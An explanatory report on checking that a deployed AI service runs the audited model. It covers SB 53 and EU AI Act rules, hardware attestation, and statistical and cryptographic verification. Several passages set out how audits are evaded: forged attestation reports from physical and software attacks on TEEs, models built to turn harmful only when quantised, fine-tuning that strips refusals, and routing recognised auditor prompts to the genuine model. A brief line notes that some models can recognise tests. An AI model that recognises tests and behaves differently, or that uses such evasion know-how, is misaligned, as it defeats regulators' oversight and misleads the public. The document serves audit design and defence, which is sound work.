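California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. They must publish a transparency report before releasing a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The California Legislature's analysis of the bill uses the same wording, and the National Law Review lists the duty among those already in effect.

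The law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial enough to report. This resembles UN Regulation 156, under which carmakers assess whether their own updates affect an approval, except that no authority first approves the AI developer's procedure. "Substantially modified" most naturally refers to changes to the model itself, such as further training. Removing a filter or rewriting a system prompt probably would not count, although either can affect the public more than a round of training.

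The European Union's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes between AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them. A high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count, much as the FDA's predetermined plans allow for medical devices. Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to as late as December 2027.

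This definition comes closest to the third standard because it depends on the effect of a change, not which file changed. A new system prompt can count as a substantial modification, while a planned quantisation might not. The provider usually makes the first judgement, so the definition's reliability depends on the quality of the provider's tests.

The EU treats general-purpose models differently. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, further training by the original developer does not create a new model. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>.

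Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. A company could retrain that model with 10<sup>22</sup> calculations, a thousandth of the threshold, and remove much of its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Further training can weaken a model's safety even when the data is harmless, as *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* notes. The guidelines' threshold determines who must keep documents and answer to the Commission, and a regulator should not use it to decide whether an old audit still applies. The EU's voluntary code of practice is more useful for that purpose because it calls for developers of the most powerful models to update their safety reports when a change seriously undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

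### Matching the standard to the audit

An auditor can make several kinds of claim about a model, and they do not all need the same standard:

| Claim | Suitable standard | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| An examination of the weights found no sign of hidden behaviour | Identical weights | The auditor examined the file that the company will load, after any quantisation |
| The model cannot carry out a certain attack, even without filters | Identical weights | Users have no better tools and no more computing time than the testers had |
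| The public service blocks requests for help with that attack | Identical weights and serving configuration | The audit covers each app and each group of users |
| The health chatbot recommends an ambulance in 98% of suitable cases | Equivalent behaviour | The company has not seen the test conversations |

The last claim leaves the company the most freedom. If the company replaces the whole model with a better one, the auditor can repeat the 1,000 conversations in a day, and nobody needs to compare weights.

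Random testing does not work well for rare failures. If a chatbot gives a deadly answer once in 100,000 conversations, an auditor needs about 300,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the failure depends on a secret phrase, random testing will almost certainly never find it. To find such failures, an auditor has to examine one particular model closely, and the findings apply to the public service only if the company runs that model's weights in a configuration that the examination covered.

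A regulator can also combine the standards. It could require the health chatbot's weights and filters to stay identical to the audited ones, but let the company rewrite the system prompt as long as the new version passes the ambulance test. The company could then correct a confusing instruction the same day, but would need a new audit before quantising the model.

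## Hardware attestation of a running AI model

A regulator checking that a health chatbot's weights and filters still match the audited ones has to do so on servers the company controls. An inspector could hash the files at the data centre, but the company might answer the public from other machines, and its software could export a clean copy for the inspector to hash, as an altered voting machine can. In remote attestation, the server's processor records what the server loads and signs the record with a key that the operator should be unable to read, so someone elsewhere can check it.

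### From start-up to a signed report

The method needs a trusted execution environment, the isolated area of a processor that attestable builds also rely on. In current servers this is usually a virtual machine with encrypted memory, which works like a separate computer inside the server. Intel and AMD sell processors with this feature, which Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP. NVIDIA offers an equivalent for GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models.

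1. When the virtual machine starts, the system hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a register in protected hardware. The register's new value is *r*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*r*<sub>old</sub>, *h*), where *H* is the hash function and *h* is the hash of the new piece. A program that starts later can add to the register but cannot set it back, so a rogue program cannot erase its own entry.
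2. The weights are often too large or too secret to include in the start-up software. In that case a program that the system has already measured hashes the weights when they arrive, and puts the result in the report.
3. The virtual machine creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key stays inside, and the public key goes into the report.
4. The verifier sends a fresh random number, as the central computer in Kansas does with its seeds, and the number goes into the report too.
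5. The chip signs the report with a secret key. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
6. The verifier checks the signature, the random number and the security settings, and compares the hashes with the reference hashes. If everything is in order, the verifier encrypts a question with the public key from the report and sends it.

Suppose the health chatbot's server returns this report, with invented and shortened values:

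| Part of the report | Value | What the regulator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Server software, including the filters | 41d9 | It matches the reference hash |
| Weights | 8ac2 | They match the hash from the audit |
| Random number | 55071 | It is the number the regulator has just sent |
| Public key | K7 | The regulator's questions are encrypted with this key |
| Debugging access | Off | It is off, because debugging tools can read memory |

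If the company quantises the model, the second value changes. If it replays an earlier report, the random number is wrong. If it forwards a genuine report from the audited machine but tries to answer the questions on another machine, that machine cannot read them because it lacks the private key for K7.

As with the security chip in VotingWorks' machines, Appel's argument against self-report does not apply here as long as the chip measures correctly and keeps its signing key secret.

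### Attestable Audits

A matching hash is useful to the public only if it can be traced to an audit. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link the two when the developer and auditor do not trust each other. The developer does not want to share the model's weights, and the auditor does not want to share the test questions because the developer could train the model on them.

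1. If the model is too big for the audit machine, the developer encrypts it and sends it to a trusted execution environment, which quantises it. The environment publishes a signed certificate that links the hash of the full model to the hash of the smaller one.
2. For the audit, the developer sends the encrypted model to a fresh environment, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. Each side first checks the environment's attestation report. The test runs in a sandbox and produces a single overall result. A signed certificate ties that result to the hashes of the model and the test, and goes into a public log.
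3. To serve the public, another environment downloads the certificates, loads the model and hashes it. If the hash differs from the one in the certificate, the environment shuts down. Otherwise users can send encrypted questions, and each answer comes with a signed record of the model, the question, the answer and the audit result.

A user who receives a dangerous answer could give the signed record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. The scheme also guards against mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version. But the certificates cover only the model and the test. A system prompt or filter is checked only if the developer builds it into the measured software and the auditor tests the model with it in place.

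Schnabl and colleagues tried the design on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, using an isolated environment, or enclave, that Amazon rents out and that cannot use a GPU. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. These are their main results, where a token is a word or part of a word:

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
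| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

A 300-token answer would take nearly three minutes in the enclave and a second and a half on the GPU. The paper reports that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but this ratio is for the ordinary processor without an enclave. By the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much. Most of the slowness came from running without a GPU, since the enclave was only a tenth slower than the ordinary processor.

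### Can an audit of the quantised model stand for the full one?

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy the full model while convincing others that the audit of its quantised copy is "a valid approximation". Their evidence is thin. The 16-bit model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on the knowledge test than the 4-bit model in the enclave. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. They attribute the gap to both precision and a difference in how much text the model could take in at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of quantisation. They also compared 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit copies under matching conditions, and the 8-bit and 4-bit copies scored almost the same, but they left out the full-precision model, which the public would be using.

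The two versions had similar toxicity rates, with about 12 toxic answers out of 500 for one and 13 for the other, but samples of this size provide little information about rare failures.

A dishonest developer could also exploit the gap between the two versions. If the quantised format allows only steps of 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so many different full models produce exactly the same quantised file. Egashira and colleagues relied on this to build models that turned harmful only when quantised. A developer could in principle do the reverse, starting from a harmless quantised model and adjusting the full weights, within the limits that rounding allows, until the full model is harmful. The certificate would truthfully link the two models' hashes, even though the auditor had tested only the harmless model.

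The safer rule is to audit the file that the public will use. Schnabl and colleagues did not, because their enclave had too little memory for the full model. They expected GPUs with built-in protection to remove that limit, but noted in 2025 that such GPUs could not yet work together on one model.

### Protected GPUs in 2026

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on up to eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs with confidential computing switched on and then off, using the same machine and files. The hardware encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs and between GPUs. The verifier receives separate reports on the processor and the GPU.

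The protection reduced the amount of text the machine could produce by about 1 to 3% when the software was well configured. For a model with 229 billion weights, the reduction was about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With standard software that lacked the right settings, the reduction was 30 to 40%. The protection also made training on eight GPUs 10 to 13% slower.

The large losses came mostly from the processor sending instructions to the GPU over an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds per instruction. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions for each step of text, the protected machine took 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one. When the software bundled all the instructions for a step into one, the protected machine took only 1.04 times as long.

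Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and they did not measure the time needed for start-up or attestation. However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, also reports low overhead, at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Running overhead is therefore a weak reason for a company to refuse attestation in 2026.

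### Services that already use attestation

Several companies offer AI services with attestation, and they mostly market it as a way to protect users' privacy. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, is the best documented. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes measurements of all the code on its servers in a log from which nobody can remove an entry without detection. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software appears in the log can read it. To run altered software for even one user, Apple would have to list that software publicly.

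In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer. Google's account of the project, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), describes the software that manages the servers as open source.

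The Canadian AI company Cohere offers attestation to business customers who rent its models. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a program on the customer's computer that checks the server before each session and sends nothing if the check fails.

| Service | Hardware | Who checks the report | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute in Apple's data centres | Apple's own chips | The user's device | Apple's public log |
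| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip | The user's device | Software that Apple has approved and publishes |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | AMD or Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs | The customer's program, with help from NVIDIA and, on Intel machines, Intel | Signed lists in a public repository |

Alibaba Cloud has a confidential AI service, according to *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), and Meta uses trusted execution environments for AI features in WhatsApp.

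None of this yet verifies that the public is using an audited model. In all three rows of the table, the reference comes from the company that wrote the software, so a match shows that the server runs what the company published. Apple has up to 90 days after logging a program to publish it for inspection, so users may rely on software that no outsider has examined. Cohere's customers can check the software themselves, because the code is open source and its builds are reproducible.

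The published measurements may also leave out the model's weights. Cohere says it measures the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the "inference workload" and the rules for what may run, but it does not name the weights. Apple protects the integrity of its model files in the same way as its code, but its commitment to publish measurements refers to code. A regulator would need the hash of the weights in the attestation report, and a certificate like the one in Attestable Audits to connect that hash to a test.

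### The audited company has the hardware

Remote attestation depends on a secret signing key inside a chip. Unlike a casino, which does not hold its inspector's signing key, the company under audit may have that chip in its own building, and only the chip's construction prevents the company from using the key.

Research since 2025 has shown that this protection is weak against someone who can open the server. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted signing keys from Intel servers using under $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such an attack at about $170,000. With a stolen key, they could sign false reports on any processor. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software without protection, by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. The servers they attacked had the status "UpToDate", so a verifier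 who required the latest security updates would still have accepted the false reports.

In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues forged the measurement in an attestation report. Their device is made from $159 of parts and can be installed in one short visit. An Intel server can then run one program while issuing a genuinely signed report that contains the hash of a different, approved program.

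Some attacks do not require physical access to the server. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) forged attestation reports on AMD servers using only software that the operator controls. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another such attack.

The chip makers distinguish sharply between physical attacks and software attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a response to TEE.fail, said the company planned no fix because physical attacks fall outside what SEV-SNP is meant to resist. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that it cannot repair the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. AMD has made at least one exception. In December 2025 it issued fixes for another attack that required physical access, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary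 Code Execution* describes that attack as outside the threat model too. When researchers found a flaw that malicious management software could exploit, AMD released fixes as a matter of course, according to its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*.

The makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the bank is worried about hackers and other tenants and can trust the cloud company to keep the servers physically secure. In an AI audit, the potential adversary is the audited company itself. It can open its own servers at leisure and already controls the operating system, and TEE.fail requires both kinds of access. An attestation report from today's Intel or AMD servers is therefore weak evidence for a regulator who suspects deliberate fraud by a company that runs its own data centre.

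Hardware attestation is still good evidence against error and unapproved updates. A company that loads the wrong weights by accident will not have tampered with its memory modules first. Forgery also requires engineers to commit deliberate fraud and keep quiet about it, whereas a company that gives a false assurance can later call it a misunderstanding.

### Keeping the hardware out of the company's hands

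If the AI developer's physical possession of the machines is the problem, another organisation can hold them. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have begun to check that a server is in a secure data centre, or to accept reports only from specific processors in known locations. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the attestation also identify the organisation that holds the machine. The verifier then has to trust that organisation, so a cloud company that has invested heavily in the AI developer would be a poor choice.

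Apple planned for physical attackers from the start. It takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server and arming a tamper switch, then checks the server again on arrival, while an outside observer monitors the process. In Google's data centres, Apple keeps a permanent record of every machine in the system. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, it requires attestation that relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so a single stolen key should not be enough to defeat it.

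One of Apple's defences prevents anyone from steering a particular user's requests to a particular server, so an attacker who has compromised a few machines sees only a small, random part of the traffic. This protects users' privacy, but it would not help a regulator, because a company that wanted to replace an audited model could do so for every user.

### Changes after loading

Even a perfectly secure chip signs only a record of what the server loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) concludes only that the verifier has evidence that the approved software was running when the system was launched. Cohere goes further and writes that its fresh reports reflect "the environment's current state". A fresh random number shows that the chip signed the report a moment ago, but some of the report's hashes may date from a start-up three weeks earlier.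 Those hashes will be the same even if an attacker has since exploited a fault in the approved software.

Operators can narrow this gap by limiting what can happen after start-up. Each of Apple's servers loads only code that Apple has signed for that server, and administrators have no remote access. Cohere's servers allow only approved programs and keep the system files read-only. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a component of the operating system instead measures AI programs while they run. This can detect a change in a program, but an attacker who gained control of the operating system might be able to disable the component.

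Restricting which code can run does not fully control how an AI service behaves, because much of its behaviour depends on data. Approved software may query a database each morning for the system prompt, the list of blocked subjects and the rule for when to use a cheaper model. The company can change all three without loading a new program or altering any hash in the attestation report. The regulator therefore has to read the approved software's code to find what data it accepts from outside, and require the company to include hashes of that data in the report.

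### Requests that go to another machine

An attestation report describes one machine, but the user's question may go to another, and an outsider can sometimes cause this. In research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, a user's device verified a genuine server but then encrypted its data for a malicious one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the team tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection, and that none prevented the attack. Meta's system for WhatsApp was among those affected.

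*TEE Anchor* gives a less alarming account of such attacks. If the report includes data specific to the connection, such as the server's certificate, the attacker also needs a private key from inside the protected area. This gives some protection against a stranger on the network, but less against the operator, who may be able to extract the key from the hardware. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* describes a design that ties the report to a key made for the current connection and holds back the user's data until the check succeeds.

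The company can also redirect requests openly, through its own approved software. Anthropic's Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model, and a server with the audited weights could similarly pass requests to an unaudited model. The hash of the audited weights would still be correct, even though the unaudited model produced the answer. The regulator would find this by reading the software if it looked for outgoing connections as well as faults.

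It would be even simpler for a company to keep ten attested servers for anyone who asks for a report and serve everyone else from ten thousand ordinary ones. Apple's design prevents this because every device requires a valid report before it sends anything. People who use a chatbot in a web browser normally have no software that enforces this requirement. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns customers that the green shield in its app shows a server's attestation status, but that server may not be the one that handled a particular request. Cohere therefore attaches to each response a certificate that the customer's software can check.

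A regulator could require such certificates for every answer and then test the service as an ordinary customer. If 5% of requests went to servers without valid attestation, 59 random requests would give a 95% chance of reaching at least one of those servers. The requests would have to come from ordinary accounts at ordinary times, since a company that recognised them could send them all to servers with valid attestation.

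## Identifying a model from its answers

Attestation requires the company to install the right hardware and hand over the reports it produces. Most outsiders can only send prompts and read the answers, as any customer can. They can't hash the weights, but they can ask many questions, repeat each one many times, and record how often each answer comes up.

Checking whether a deployed model's individual answers exactly match those of a reference copy does not work. Cai, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025) set two open models to always choose the most likely next word, which should make their answers repeatable. Over 100 prompts, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, probably because of small differences in hardware and software. An outsider therefore has to compare patterns of answers, which tests whether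 the models behave the same way, not whether their weights are identical.

### A test with one question

The usual method is a two-sample test:

1. The auditor sends the same prompts, several times each, to a reference copy of the audited model and to the public service.
2. The auditor computes a distance between the two sets of answers.
3. The auditor rejects the claim that the models are the same if the distance exceeds a threshold. Two sets of answers from one model should exceed it only rarely, for example 5% of the time.

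The auditor can make two mistakes. Rejecting a service that runs the audited model is a false accusation, and failing to reject one that runs a different model is a missed substitution. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses the standard terms for these errors, false positives and false negatives.

Suppose the auditor asks each side 100 times to pick blue, green or red, and gets these invented results:

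| Answer | Audited model | Public service | Squared difference divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 60 | 45 | 2.14 |
| Green | 30 | 33 | 0.14 |
| Red | 10 | 22 | 4.50 |

The chi-squared distance is the sum of the last column, which is 6.79 before rounding. With three possible answers, the distance between two sets from the same model exceeds 5.99 about 5% of the time and 9.21 about 1% of the time. The auditor therefore rejects the hypothesis that both sets came from the same model at the 5% threshold but not at the 1% threshold.

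If the table's percentages are the two models' true probabilities, the auditor would miss this substitution 36% of the time with the lower threshold and 60% of the time with the higher one. Collecting 400 answers from each side would cut the miss rate at the higher threshold to about 1%.

The auditor needs far more answers to detect smaller differences, because the distance depends on the square of each gap. If the gaps were a tenth as large, the auditor would need about 100 times as many answers. If a company sends only a fifth of its requests to the substitute, every gap shrinks to a fifth of its size, so the auditor needs about 25 times as many.

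### Eleven services that differed from the published weights

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied this idea to longer texts. They compared two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where the characters or word pieces matched. If two sets of answers come from the same model, an answer should resemble those in the other set as much as those in its own. The distance between the sets is the average agreement within the first, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them.

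With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected quantised or watermarked versions of five open models with a median success rate of 77.4%, at a false-accusation rate of 5%. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that a company adds to text so that it can recognise the text later.)

In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial services, run by nine companies, that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run their own copies for comparison. Eleven services differed from Meta's weights. The test's threshold allowed a 1% false positive rate, so chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one of these results. An audit with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

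The eleven services may have quantised the weights or handled a sampling setting wrongly, so the result does not show that they secretly ran other models. Perplexity's services failed every test, and the answers from its version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But Perplexity's answers also varied less than Meta's, which a different sampling setting could explain. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose services passed every test, and the paper declares this conflict of interest.

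### Quantised copies and mixed traffic

Later work found limits to tests that use only text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell quantised copies of models from the originals, using 10,000 answers from each version. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance, although the same method had earlier told different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

They also tried the distance measure from *Model Equality Testing* on 8-bit copies. It detected copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time, even when the copy produced every answer. It worked better for larger models, but when the copy produced only a fifth of the answers, the test flagged the service no more often than it would flag an honest one.

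Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use the reference model's weights to get more information from each request. For each of 100 ordinary prompts, they collect one answer from the service and 100 from their own copy of the reference model. They use the reference model to score how unlikely each answer's words are, then find where the service's answer ranks among the 100. If the models are the same, the ranks across the prompts should spread evenly from lowest to highest.

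The method was tested on three models with 3 to 9 billion weights. The detection rate, averaged over every possible share of substituted traffic, was 39 to 64% for 4-bit copies and 86 to 90% for hidden system prompts that switch off a model's safety behaviour. For 8-bit copies of two of the models, it was about 5%, the same as the false-accusation rate. The method also needs the weights, so an outsider cannot use it on a closed model.

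### Why a small amount of fine-tuning can escape notice

Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, can change a model much less than quantisation does. Zhu and colleagues detected fine-tuning within one pass through 500 examples, but a few steps of gentler training may raise the chance of an answer only from 60% to 60.1%. An auditor who sees only the answers would need millions of them to detect that change.

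Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next words, as logarithms. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one word or part of a word in reply, and record these log-probabilities. The values vary a little between requests, so the test compares the averages of two sets of ten requests, one from each side.

The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models. The test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Overall, an altered model scored a larger distance than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for *Model Equality Testing* with equally few answers per prompt and 50% for guessing. Checking a service every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents.

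Changes made with LoRA, a common, low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, were hard to detect with any of the methods. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. Even a very precise test will miss a change that appears only when the prompt contains a secret phrase.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the companies about the earlier changes. Two replied that they could not share details, and two did not answer, so nobody outside the companies knows how many were new models and how many were new hardware or software. Because the method compares a service with its own past, it can't reveal a substitution that happened before monitoring began. The "golden" hashes that ES&S told counties to make after installation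 have the same limitation.

Companies can easily withhold the data. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI set a minimum of 16 units of output for some of its models on OpenRouter. This blocked the one-word request there, but OpenAI's own interface still allowed it.

### Harmless changes that trigger alarms

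A statistical test detects any systematic difference, whatever the cause. Zhu and colleagues found that a test using the *Model Equality Testing* distance rejected one company's Mistral service every time, while their own test rarely did. The service omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

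Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, audited relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. Their test was much the same as in the colour example. They asked five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compared the answers with 1,000 stored reference answers to each question. The reference answers usually come from the developer's own service, so the method works on closed models. They tried it on 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four they studied most closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, and each audit cost less than five cents.

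The researchers then changed the model's settings but not the model itself. When they asked DeepSeek's model for a particular style or format, such as lower-case answers, the test rejected it at least 99% of the time. Even minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, made the test reject Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31% of audits. These rejections are false accusations if the company promised only the same model, but they reveal a real breach if it promised the same serving configuration.

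A regulator auditing the developer itself can't rely on the developer's service for reference answers, because that service is under suspicion. The regulator would have to record the answers during the audit, in every configuration the developer may use, and keep the questions secret.

### CertClaim and the list of authorised configurations

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, study coding agents, which are AI services that read, edit and run a customer's code. Their test includes the agent's system prompt and other settings, which the company providing the agent controls and may legitimately change.

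Lu and colleagues first showed that comparing a service with a single reference configuration works badly. They set up honest services that ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B in nine plausible configurations. The tests by Gao's and Zhu's groups both rejected every audit in which the service had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. When Lu and colleagues compared their own evidence with the default configuration alone, they falsely accused 68.6% of honest services.

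Quadrupling the number of coding tasks raised the average false-accusation rate across the open models from 23.7% to 37%. Honest configurations do behave differently from the default, so a larger sample makes the test more likely to flag a harmless difference. Loosening the threshold did not help either, because some honest configurations differed more from the default than three altered versions of the model did. A threshold loose enough to pass all the honest configurations also passed those three altered versions.

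CertClaim instead compares the service with each authorised configuration in turn. For each comparison it computes a p-value, the chance that an honest service in that configuration would differ at least this much. The auditor rejects the company's claim only if the evidence rules out every configuration on the list. Suppose the company may run its model with reasoning on or off, and the auditor obtains these invented p-values:

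| Authorised configuration | From coding behaviour | From separate test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.40 | 0.001 |
| Reasoning off | 0.002 | 0.30 |

An honest service must use one configuration throughout the audit, but neither configuration fits both kinds of evidence. The coding behaviour fits only the first, and the answers to the test questions fit only the second, so neither kind of evidence would be enough to reject the claim by itself. To keep the overall false-accusation rate at 5% with two kinds of evidence, the auditor rules out a configuration if either of its p-values is 0.025 or less. Each row contains a p-value that low, so the auditor rejects the claim.

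A basic audit takes six coding sessions plus the separate questions. The auditor needs the weights of an open model, or trusted access to a closed one, to collect reference data for every configuration. Lu and colleagues tested claims about eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in experiments involving 44 models. At a false-accusation rate of 1%, they detected 97% of substitutions on average. They had least success when they blended Devstral, a small coding model, with its predecessor. Blends that took only 10 or 25% from the older weights changed the agent's behaviour less than the authorised settings did.

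The false-accusation rate holds only for configurations on the list. If the company adds a new system prompt and nobody updates the list, a service running the certified model may fail the test. A certificate for an AI service could include such a list, much as the EAC certifies a voting system in a specific configuration.

### Giving the auditor the genuine model

A dishonest company can pass any of these tests if it knows which requests come from the auditor. Cai and colleagues describe how the company's software could compare each incoming prompt with known test questions, then send matches to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. This would work even if the models could not recognise a test, though some can. The five questions that Miao and colleagues used would be especially easy to spot, since an audit repeats each one 50 times.

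Lu and colleagues simulated this trick with a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B. Without it, CertClaim detected the copy in every audit. When the genuine model answered half of the separate test questions, the detection rate fell to 15%.

They also tested whether a company could recognise the coding sessions. After seeing ten leaked audits, a simple text classifier recognised at least 99.6% of later audits that used artificial tasks. When the auditor took real problems from the same software projects as other customers did, the classifier recognised at most 1.1% of audits while also flagging 1% of ordinary requests. An auditor should therefore draw prompts from the kinds of work customers send. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary prompts, once each, for the same reason, but they did not test their method against a company that knew how it worked. The requests also have to come from ordinary accounts,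 as with checks of attested servers.

### A secret mark in the model's summaries

If the company cooperates beforehand, the auditor doesn't need special questions. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the short summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show beside the answer.

1. Before release, the auditor gets access to the model and uses a secret key to choose about 30% of its vocabulary.
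2. The auditor trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those words in its summaries. The company runs the add-on but must not be able to extract it or the key.
3. Later, the auditor takes a summary from the public service, counts the secret words and checks whether the number is normal for that model.

The last step needs no access to the company's servers and no special prompt, so a customer could supply the summary. In tests with four models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights, the auditor detected an average of 97.5% to 100% of substitutions, depending on the subject, with a false-accusation rate of 1%.

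The method was much less reliable for some quantised copies. It flagged an 8-bit copy of the smallest model only 3.6% of the time on programming tasks. Rewriting the summaries with a second language replaced many of the words and cut the average detection rate on mathematics to 79%. Zhang and colleagues also trained substitutes to imitate genuine summaries, and in the worst case 63% of the imitations passed.

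Even a genuine summary does not show which model wrote the answer. A company could have the audited model write the summaries and a cheaper one write the answers. Preventing this requires a way to show that the same model wrote both, such as attestation.

### How much weight a rejection can bear

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 services, 20 of which run a substitute for the certified model. A test with a 97% detection rate and a 1% false-accusation rate would flag about 19 of those 20 and about ten honest services, so roughly a third of the accused would be innocent. If the false-accusation rate were 5%, the test would flag more than twice as many honest services as dishonest ones.

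Repeating the test would clear most services that failed by chance, but a service that failed because of a missing space or an unlisted system prompt would fail again. A rejection therefore justifies an investigation but not a penalty. The regulator should ask for the configuration in use during the test and repeat the comparison with the audited model in that configuration.

If the service passes, the regulator can rule out crude substitutions in the traffic it tested, such as a much smaller model answering every request. A pass is weak evidence that the company didn't use an 8-bit copy, lightly fine-tune the model or recognise the test requests. To check a disputed answer, the regulator could have someone rerun the certified model on the same request, ideally with the same random choices. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes this kind of check from tests that only compare distributions.

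## Recomputing or proving a model's output

Suppose the health chatbot tells a man with chest pains to take an antacid and go to bed, and the company insists that the audited model wrote that answer. Two methods can link a single answer to a particular set of weights, which a statistical test can't do because it compares patterns across many answers. A verifier can rerun the model on the same request, or the company can supply a mathematical proof that the weights produced the answer. Unlike hardware attestation, neither method requires the verifier to trust a chip in the company's building.

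### Rerunning logged requests

A regulator could organise the reruns like this:

1. The auditor hashes the weights it tested, and the company commits to serving the model with that hash.
2. The company logs every request, including the full text that the model received, the sampling settings, the random seed and the answer.
3. Each night the company publishes one hash that fixes the whole log. To compute it, the company hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree.
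4. The regulator picks entries at random. The company hands them over with the hashes that connect them to the published one. In a log of a million entries, 20 hashes are enough for each entry.
5. A verifier who holds a copy of the weights reruns the requests and compares the results.

The company must publish the hash before it learns which entries the regulator will request. Otherwise it could answer everyone with a model that costs less to run, then use the audited model to rewrite only the requested entries. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems has presented CommitLLM, a protocol of this general kind for models with public weights. It lets companies keep their normal GPU servers.

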